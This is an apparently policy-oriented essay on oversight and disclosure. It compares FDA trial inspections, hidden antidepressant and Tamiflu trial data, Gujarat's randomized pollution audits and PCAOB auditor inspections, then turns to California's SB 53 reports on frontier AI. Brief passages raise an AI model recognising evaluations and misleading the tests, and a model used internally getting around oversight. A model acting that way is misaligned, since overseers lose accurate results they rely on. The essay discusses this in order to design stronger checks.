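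The FDA inspects clinical trial sites to check whether the patients and records behind the data are real. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, HHS, reports 2,855 site inspections in fiscal years 2000 through 2005. The FDA had no list of trial sites, so the inspector general's office estimated the total by multiplying the 15,268 applications to begin human testing by an average of 23 sites per trial. That gives about 350,000 sites, of which the FDA had inspected just under 1%.

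At the FDA's drug center, inspectors recorded violations in about 73% of the 2,090 inspections with a recommendation on file. They judged 195 cases serious enough for official action, but headquarters changed 133 of those ratings, mostly to a lower category that didn't require the site to respond. The usual reasons were that lawyers and reviewers considered the violations too minor for a warning letter, or that the site had promised to improve. Headquarters also changed 145 of the 567 ratings where the inspector had recommended no action. In interviews, 18 of 19 supervisors said headquarters rarely or never commented on their inspectors' reports, so inspectors had little chance to learn what headquarters considered serious.

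The FDA rarely went beyond a warning letter, even after its most serious inspection findings. Across its three centers that oversee drugs, biological products and medical devices, the FDA placed 348 inspections in the most serious category. It sent warning letters in 244 of those cases, began disqualification proceedings in 26 and threw out the data in two. The device center made only 36 follow-up visits after 1,048 inspections that found violations.

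About three quarters of all inspections were routine checks, generally of trials that had already ended. Data checks usually took place two to three years after a trial finished, too late to protect its patients. New drug applications often triggered these checks. Because the applications arrived unpredictably and had short deadlines, staff in four of the 19 district offices said they had canceled other inspections to keep up. Triggered checks can therefore displace inspections that have no trigger.

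The 1% figure includes trials of drugs that never reached an application, so it might understate how closely the FDA examined the trials that supported applications. A 2010 report by the same inspector general suggests that any understatement was small, since the agency had inspected fewer than 1% of the foreign sites in trials supporting applications approved in fiscal year 2008. Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* adds that sites in Central and South America averaged about 130 participants, against fewer than 40 in Western Europe. Inspecting a large site covers more of the evidence, and the FDA lists an unusually high number of patients among its reasons for choosing a site to inspect.

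Such thin inspection is less alarming than it sounds because many people share the work of a drug trial. If a trial has 23 sites of equal size, fraud at one of them affects about 4% of the patients, and statisticians can remove that site and check whether the result still holds. An AI developer often runs all its tests itself, on its own computers. An error or a lie by the developer could affect every result, so inspecting 1% of the work would give much less protection.

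### What an AI office could not copy

The FDA's power to refuse sale matters most. If a company stalls over missing data, the FDA can wait, because the drug can't be sold without its approval. An AI office without that power has to rely on a modest fine. But an approval system for AI would need much faster reviews than the FDA's, because a ten-month review would outlast many models. The deadline studies give some reason to worry about what reviewers would miss at that speed.

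AI regulators would also struggle to copy the practice of agreeing on outcomes in advance, since nobody can run a trial to count catastrophes. They could still copy the timing by having each developer file a dated statement, before testing begins, of the result that would make the developer delay or restrict a model. Staff could then tell if the developer ignored its threshold, even if they disagreed with where it was set.

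Fees would transfer to AI more easily. If Anthropic had paid the FDA's $4.6 million for each of five system cards in 2026, the fees would have totaled $23 million, enough to employ more than 50 specialists for a year at an assumed $400,000 each. But with so few developers paying, losing one could cause a large budget shortfall, so an AI office would need a guaranteed minimum from public funds.

An AI office could do better than the FDA at repeating experiments. No regulator can rerun a five-year trial on thousands of patients, but an AI office could repeat many of a developer's tests within days. It would need the developer's questions, settings and grading rules, and access to the same version of the model. However, if the model recognized the original test as a test, it might also recognize the repeat, and the office would get the same misleading result.

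## Drug trials: the public record against the regulator's file

Drug trials are the best-measured case of tiered disclosure because outsiders can sometimes compare what a company told the regulator with what doctors read. The FDA gets the results of every mid- and late-stage trial behind an application, and it publishes its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves. Doctors mostly rely on journal articles, and companies strongly influence which trials are published and how the articles present them.

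### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all. They then searched for the matching published articles to compare with the reviews.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published in a journal, 11 appeared in articles that made the result look positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. The articles covered 51 trials and made 48 of them (94%) look successful, while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

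The articles also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers measure a drug's strength by its effect size, which is the difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the normal spread between patients. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher.

Psychiatric News noted that each drug still beat placebo when Turner's team counted all the trials. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, which pooled 522 published and unpublished trials, also found that every drug beat placebo, mostly by a modest amount. The missing trials mattered more for judging how well a drug worked than whether it worked, as when a doctor weighs a modest benefit against side effects or chooses between two drugs whose results the journals had inflated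 by different amounts.

Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the negative trials or journal editors had rejected them. Either way, the outcome resembles Milgrom's prediction that a reader who sees only part of the evidence will see the favorable part. Someone checking each article for errors would have missed most of the problem, because 22 of the negative trials had no article.

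### Better reporting for newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise, under the same title, for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. These drugs had 30 trials, half of them positive. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, seven appeared with their disappointing results stated plainly, which is 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 2022 paper counts four such trials among the older drugs, one more than the original.)

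Six of the remaining eight trials were never published, and five of those six tested vilazodone. The drug's effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals.

The company ran the other two trials, both of desvenlafaxine, separately, and neither succeeded. The only article about them pooled the two and handled patients who dropped out differently from the company's chosen main method. The pooled result became statistically significant, and the article reported it in the abstract and at the start of the results section, but didn't report the separate failures until the fifth page of that section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the original method, the effect was 0.10 and could easily have been zero.

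Across the four newer drugs, the effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. This inflation was half as large as before, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But that comparison favors the companies, because the FDA approves the doses that did well.

Reporting improved, but four drugs are too few to say exactly why. Medical journals began to require advance registration of trials in the mid-2000s, and in 2007 Congress passed a law requiring companies to register trials and post the results. Over the same period, lawsuits and bad publicity made hiding a trial riskier. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, so they may have been harder to leave unpublished.

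The comparison was possible because the FDA receives trial plans before the trials start, so its file includes the trials that failed. Matching the two records took a lot of work because some trials had no registry number, and Turner and colleagues had to match them with articles by design, length, drugs and number of patients. Having the same number on both documents would have saved most of that work.

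The public can make this comparison only for drugs that reached the market, because the FDA has traditionally published little about the applications it turns down. But in 2025 the agency began publishing batches of its complete response letters. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency plans a rule that would let it release such letters proactively. Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*, lists inspection records among the agency's next priorities.

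### The duty to post results

The 2007 law created a second public version that the journals don't control. Companies and universities must post a summary of results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government registry, normally within a year after a trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* (2026), the summary must cover the main and secondary outcomes and any harmful events. The requirement applies to trials that test FDA-regulated products and have a link to the United States, except Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people.

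Under the detailed rules, the first results were due in January 2018. By September 2019, 4,209 trials had passed their deadline. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of those trials, and on time or late for 64%. Companies complied more often than universities.

More recent counts show better compliance. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the law. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker that puts the missing share at 21.5%. These figures suggest that sponsors have posted results for 70% to 79% of trials, but the counts cover different sets of trials, and the FDA didn't say which years it had examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) points out. Results are still often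 late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average wait for results exceeded the one-year limit.

Missing registry results don't always mean that someone is hiding bad news. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 69% had a journal article, and 81% had reported in some form within five years. Academics probably care more about articles than about registry entries. But the article is the version in which the author chooses what to emphasize.

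### Ten letters and no fines

Anyone can look up a registered trial and see that it has no results, so the probability of detecting missing results should be close to 1. The law also currently allows fines of up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), or about $5.5 million for a year's delay. But fines start only if the sponsor ignores a formal notice for 30 days, and the FDA hardly ever sends one.

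Between 2013 and the spring of 2026, the FDA sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones, and it fined nobody, according to McDermott. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. The few formal notices seem to work, since an earlier count by UAEM, a campaign group of students and researchers, found that they usually brought in the missing results. UAEM petitioned the FDA to publish its preliminary notices and start imposing fines. The agency agreed to publish the notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

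The FDA's inaction has a practical cause as well as a political one. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, says the law is so badly written that staff have to search each trial's files to determine whether the duty applies. Staff can spot missing results in seconds, but they need much longer to prove a violation. An AI law that required developers to report only "significant" tests would create the same problem, because the regulator would have to argue that an omitted test was significant before it could penalize the omission.

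In March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results and asked them to check their own compliance. The agency described this as a way to get the most from existing resources without reviewing each case. Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the campaign, has since left, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), so the follow-up may depend on his successor's priorities.

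There is some reason to expect the emails to help. In Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*, TranspariMED founder Till Bruckner writes that reporting in Europe rose from 50% to 84% over six years, after politicians and regulators sent reminders that they had no power to enforce, while US reporting rose from 50% to 76%. Bruckner had campaigned for reminders, and Europe and the United States differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Europe's record is also uneven. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, results were available within three years for 69% of private-sector trials that ended in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones, although European law now allows fines.

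Reminders suit sponsors who have forgotten the duty or never knew about it, which probably describes many university researchers. Frontier developers are few and have lawyers who track these laws, so an AI office should expect less from reminders. Bruckner also wants fines for the minority who refuse to comply.

Sponsors have a better record when the regulator expects a particular study. According to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), companies completed the follow-up studies the FDA had specified for nearly nine in ten drugs with such obligations, and published the vast majority of the results.

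### The full report and the Tamiflu dispute

A registry entry is still a summary. After each trial, the company also writes a much more detailed clinical study report for regulators. It covers the plan, the statistical methods, the results for every outcome and the harmful events, and can run to thousands of pages with its appendices. A journal article on the same trial might be ten pages long.

The dispute over Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, showed how far the public record of a drug's trials can diverge from the regulator's file. Governments stockpiled Tamiflu against a pandemic, and Britain spent more than £400 million on it. In 2006 the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers that reviews medical evidence, concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. Its review relied on a 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials, only two of which had appeared in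 full in journals.

In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese pediatrician, asked how Cochrane could vouch for the other eight trials. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche at first wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement, then sent only parts of the reports. That December the reviewers dropped the pooled article and said the remaining evidence on complications was insufficient.

They then decided to use clinical study reports instead of journal articles. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, released some of the reports in 2011, and Roche handed over the full set in 2013 after a long public campaign. The resulting review, published in April 2014, drew on more than 160,000 pages and also covered Relenza, a similar drug made by GlaxoSmithKline.

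The review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but caused nausea and vomiting. It found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of the hospital. The apparent reduction in pneumonia depended on doctors' unconfirmed reports and did not appear in trials that used a stricter diagnostic form. The full reports confirmed the modest benefit described in the articles but did not support the claim that the drug reduced complications, which had been a main argument for stockpiling it.

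The full reports didn't end the argument. In a 2015 *Lancet* paper funded by Roche through a foundation, Dobson and colleagues reanalyzed data on individual patients. They found that among patients with confirmed influenza, Tamiflu cut chest complications needing antibiotics from 8.7% to 4.9%. The Cochrane reviewers had counted everyone who took the drug, partly because they suspected that it affected the test for infection. Both choices are defensible, but the two sides now disagreed about which patients to count, and other researchers could judge that for themselves. In 2009, nobody outside Roche and the regulators could examine most of the trials.

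Regulators had the detail all along. The US label for Tamiflu stated that nobody had shown it to prevent the serious bacterial infections that can accompany influenza, but doctors and health ministries kept citing the published article that pooled the trials. Even when a confidential file is accurate and its readers are competent, everyone else can remain misinformed.

At five minutes a page, one person would need nearly seven working years to read 160,000 pages, and the whole effort took almost five years from Hayashi's question. Cochrane's reviewers could justify that much work because governments were buying millions of doses of the drug. Nobody will do it for every product, so outsiders will not read most full reports even when they are public.

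### What Europe publishes

After the Tamiflu case and several disputes over access to its files, the EMA adopted a policy in 2014 of publishing the clinical reports in new drug applications once it has decided on them. The first reports appeared in October 2016. The EMA publishes the company's overview and summaries and the study reports, with the trial plans and statistical methods, but not the records of individual patients. Companies propose passages to black out, and the agency decides whether to agree.

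Checking those proposals before publication takes staff time. The EMA suspended the policy for most drugs at the end of 2018, when it was losing staff and moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for COVID-19 products and resumed publication for drugs with new active substances in September 2023. A shortage of review capacity therefore stopped most detailed publication for nearly five years.

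### Privacy, trade secrets and misuse

Patients in a small trial may be recognizable even without their names. If a report says that a 43-year-old woman with a rare disease had a stroke at the only trial site in Denmark, her neighbors may know who she is. Companies can remove the age and the country, but each deletion makes the report less useful to someone investigating the stroke.

Companies also object that rivals could learn how to design a trial, or use the reports to win approval in another country. These worries are reasonable, and the EMA's terms of use forbid commercial use. But in January 2020 the EU's highest court rejected the argument that clinical study reports are confidential as a class. To keep a particular passage confidential, a company has to show what harm its release would cause. Companies may still write less candid reports when they know rivals will read them, much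 as some listed companies redacted more when an accounting rule made them disclose more elsewhere.

Outside analysts can misuse data too. A report with hundreds of outcomes will contain some alarming differences by chance, and a critic can pick one out just as a company can pick a flattering one. Publishing the trial plan with the results makes selective reporting by either side easier to spot.

The misuse objection is much stronger for AI filings than for drug trials. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help an attacker, and test questions that reach the internet may end up in the next model's training data. Publishing that material in full, following the EMA's approach, would be a mistake. Giving a vetted outsider access to the confidential file would be enough to catch a system card that misrepresented it.

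### Tying the short version to the long one

Journal articles and FDA reviews coexisted for years without one correcting the other. They became useful together when researchers could list every trial in the FDA's file and look for its article. A tiered regime for AI could make the same check possible by giving each safety test a number when the developer plans it, and requiring the public system card to list every numbered test with its outcome or the reason for omitting the outcome. If a developer registered 60 tests and its card accounted for 45, a journalist could find the gap in a few minutes without seeing any dangerous detail. Only someone with access to the full file could check whether the card described the 45 fairly.

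The numbering works in medicine partly because companies can't easily run a secret trial. They need patients, hospitals and, for a new drug in the United States, a plan on file with the FDA before the first dose. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, see the result, and only then decide whether to register it. To rule that out, an outsider would need the developer's logs of what it ran, not just the list of tests it submitted.

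## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A regulator without the staff to examine companies' records can require the companies to hire auditors to do it. An auditor can inspect the records, take samples and question employees, and the government pays almost nothing. But an auditor who wants the same client next year has a reason to report no problems.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers repeated the auditors' measurements.

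### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board had about 20,000 plants to regulate, and its inspections were not keeping them within pollution limits. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, take air and water samples, and report to both the plant and the board.

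The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them, and the industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

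### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
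- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare two measurements of the same chimney or drain in both groups.

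Audit reports under the old system turned out to be largely false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, where it satisfies the law without attracting attention.

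The gap was also wide across all the pollutants together. The percentages below follow from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the colleges' | 35% | 86% |

In the earlier worked example, an auditor was a worthwhile replacement for the regulator only if it reported at least 40% of what it found. Gujarat's auditors fell short of that threshold under the old system and far exceeded it under the new one. The threshold came from invented numbers, though, and applies only loosely here.

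The improvement might have come from better auditors volunteering for the new system, not from any change in behavior. The researchers could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong, says that plants cut "air and water pollutants by 28 percent". This overstates the air results,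 since the estimated fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been zero.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Honest reports changed behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

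The size of the effect also depends on extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had a history of violations and had high readings on other samples too.

### What the design could not separate

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part caused the results. The sample was too small to test the parts separately.

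Reported pollution at new-system plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay mattered, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The evidence that the repeat measurements mattered is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated at an old-system plant became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realized it could happen again.

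Duflo and colleagues argue that most parts of the reform would be weak alone. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Repeat measurements would do less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. This reasoning is convincing but untested. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

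The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### What Gujarat and India kept

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. Academic experts recheck the auditors' work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie lists paying auditors for accuracy among the parts Gujarat kept, although that part has the best separate evidence.

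In August 2025 India's national government issued its own audit rules, which also require auditors to be assigned at random. But India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) left the fees to later guidelines, and one clause still has auditors working "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the plant's owner). If that clause lets owners commission the audits that count, the old conflict of interest will return. Under the rules, audits supplement government inspections and do not replace them.

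### Enron's auditor and the board that followed

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. As the SEC began to investigate, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already lost its clients and given up auditing.

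The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC that inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. Congress also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and limited the other services an auditor can sell to its client. Companies still pay their own auditors, though, and Congress did not require them to change auditors periodically, as three former SEC chairs had recommended.

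The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least every three years. Inspectors review a sample of audits and choose most of them because the risk is high. The figure that gets the most attention is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed off on the accounts without enough evidence. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the industry, points out that such a finding doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, and that the sample doesn't represent all of a firm's audits.

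### Whether inspections improve audits

Some foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients managed earnings less. These differences did not exist before inspections began. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after PCAOB inspections started, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more.

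Both studies examine the introduction of inspections, so they provide less evidence on whether a smaller or gentler program would keep the benefit, which has become the more pressing question. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that deficiency rates at the largest firms have dropped sharply.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
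| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Smaller firms do worse in inspections. Eight mid-sized firms had faults in about half of their inspected audits in 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams*, 2025). The PCAOB faulted 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

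Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the drop in its inspection deficiency rate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reasons for suspicion. If nothing had changed at the firm, a drop this large would occur by chance only about once in 6,000 times. The earlier trend for the Big Four pointed to a combined deficiency rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, but the actual rate was 8%. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement but nothing similar for this one.

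The article suggests that the board, or possibly the SEC, may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Firms see a draft of their report and have 30 days to object. The final reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated May 21, 2026, and Ernst & Young's is dated two months later, which would fit a long argument over its contents. The article acknowledges that this is speculation.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that acting chair George Botic was already certain in 2025, before the new chair took office, that rates would fall again. Inspectors may also have chosen easier audits, which would lower the rate without anyone removing a finding. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart. The PCAOB could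 help by reporting separately on the audits it picks at random, since a change in how inspectors judge risk would not affect those.

### Pressure on the inspectors

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and handed its work to the SEC, but the Senate took that part out. The SEC then removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

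The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million in 2026, and *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut that still needs the SEC's approval. The board expected to shrink from 864 employees to 817 over 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Larger reductions may follow, as the Financial Times reported in May that the board was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff (Going Concern, *Friday Footnotes*, 2026). SEC chair Paul Atkins calls the board's mission "crucial" but says that regulators must not burden businesses excessively, according to CFO Dive.

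The PCAOB is also asking less of auditors. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It has proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, as Law360 reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Its new five-year plan focuses enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That is a reasonable way to use a smaller staff, but a careless audit causes damage only if the accounts are wrong, and once the damage has occurred it is too late to warn investors.

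### Conditions for a trustworthy outside check

The Gujarat experiment and the history of the PCAOB point to five questions about any outside check.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | US company audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | The company's audit committee |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat rate | The company, at a negotiated price |
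| Who rechecks? | Almost nobody | Independent colleges | The PCAOB |
| What standard applies? | Legal pollution limits | The same limits | Accounting and auditing standards |
| Who gets the full report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The company, while investors get a short opinion |

A regulator can manage with fewer rechecks and smaller penalties if someone other than the client selects and pays the auditor. Suppose a client brings its auditor $500,000 in profit a year and will stay for five years if the auditor overlooks a problem. Overlooking it is then worth $2.5 million. If a regulator rechecks one audit in 50 and always spots the lapse, the penalty must exceed $125 million to deter the auditor. If it rechecks one in five, as in Gujarat, the threshold falls to $12.5 million. When someone else assigns the auditor and sets the fee, the client has no future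 business to offer and would have to pay a bribe, which is riskier for both sides.

Random assignment has a drawback when auditors need time to learn a client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A term of several years that the client can neither shorten nor renew would preserve most of the benefit of random assignment.

Rechecking works only if two competent people should get the same answer. The Gujarat colleges used the same methods at the same outlets as the auditors, so a large difference meant that someone had been careless or dishonest. Company accounts leave more room for disagreement because they contain estimates, such as the future value of a business, and tests of AI models leave even more.

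The regulator needs the auditor's full report directly from the auditor, before the client can soften it. The public may not need all of it. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. It published criticisms from one report on this basis in March 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but outsiders see only the criticisms that firms failed to resolve, so they can't judge whether the board is too easily satisfied.

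### When checking the auditor saves work

Suppose one firm audits 200 companies and lets 20 of them file false accounts, and a regulator has time to examine 20 files. If the regulator picks companies at random and penalizes only those it catches, it will catch about two of the 20 on average. But it has an 89% chance of finding at least one, and if the penalty falls on the auditor, the auditor could lose all 200 clients over a single false file. It therefore has reason to be strict with every company.

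Examining an audit is also quicker than repeating it, because the auditor has already gathered the evidence, but it still takes many people. The PCAOB had 864 employees at the end of 2025, almost three times as many as the SEC program that reviews company filings. It inspected 312 audits at the six largest firms that year.

Relying on auditors saves a regulator less work when each auditor has few clients. If an auditor had only two, the regulator would do about as much work as it would checking the companies itself, and the auditor would depend heavily on keeping both. Auditors of AI developers would probably have few clients, since there are so few developers.

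The deterrent to bad auditing also disappears if the regulator is unwilling to ban a bad auditor. Andersen's collapse cut the number of very large accounting firms from five to four. Banning another would leave three to take on its clients, and the firms know a regulator would hesitate to do this. The regulator can still impose smaller penalties, but they have to be large enough to outweigh the value of a client.

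Finally, the regulator that inspects auditors needs outside scrutiny too. The pollution board in Gujarat let researchers publish evidence that its system had failed, which helped persuade it to change. The law keeps the PCAOB's inspection records confidential, so Congress may be the only body that can find out why the 2025 results were so good.

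## Frontier AI reports in California and New York

A draft of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) would have required outside audits of the state's largest AI developers from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before passing the bill in September 2025. The law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on what developers write about themselves. They publish some of it and send some only to the state, so SB 53 combines tiered disclosure with a small confidential deposit.

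### Four kinds of filing

The text in AGORA sets out four main duties.

| Filing | Who must file | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed at least yearly |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the time of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another schedule |
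| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it on | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both kinds of confidential filing are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist has no right to see them.

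The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

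One of the law's better features is that developers who make a material change to their framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Investors often miss important rewording in company annual reports, and this rule helps readers find such changes in a framework. But the developer first judges whether a change is material.

The required contents of a transparency report depend on the developer's revenue. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to give only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish anything about risk. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took under its framework.

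### The phrases that leave detail to the filer

The most important of these terms is "summary". Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments. For models they use internally, they must give the state only "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk". The law doesn't set a minimum length or list the figures a summary must contain.

A developer can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer" if it tells the office in writing. The law doesn't require the office to approve the schedule, although the state could presumably argue that a very long interval isn't reasonable. A developer that released models as often as Anthropic did in 2026 but reported only once a year could use and replace several models internally before the office received any report on the first.

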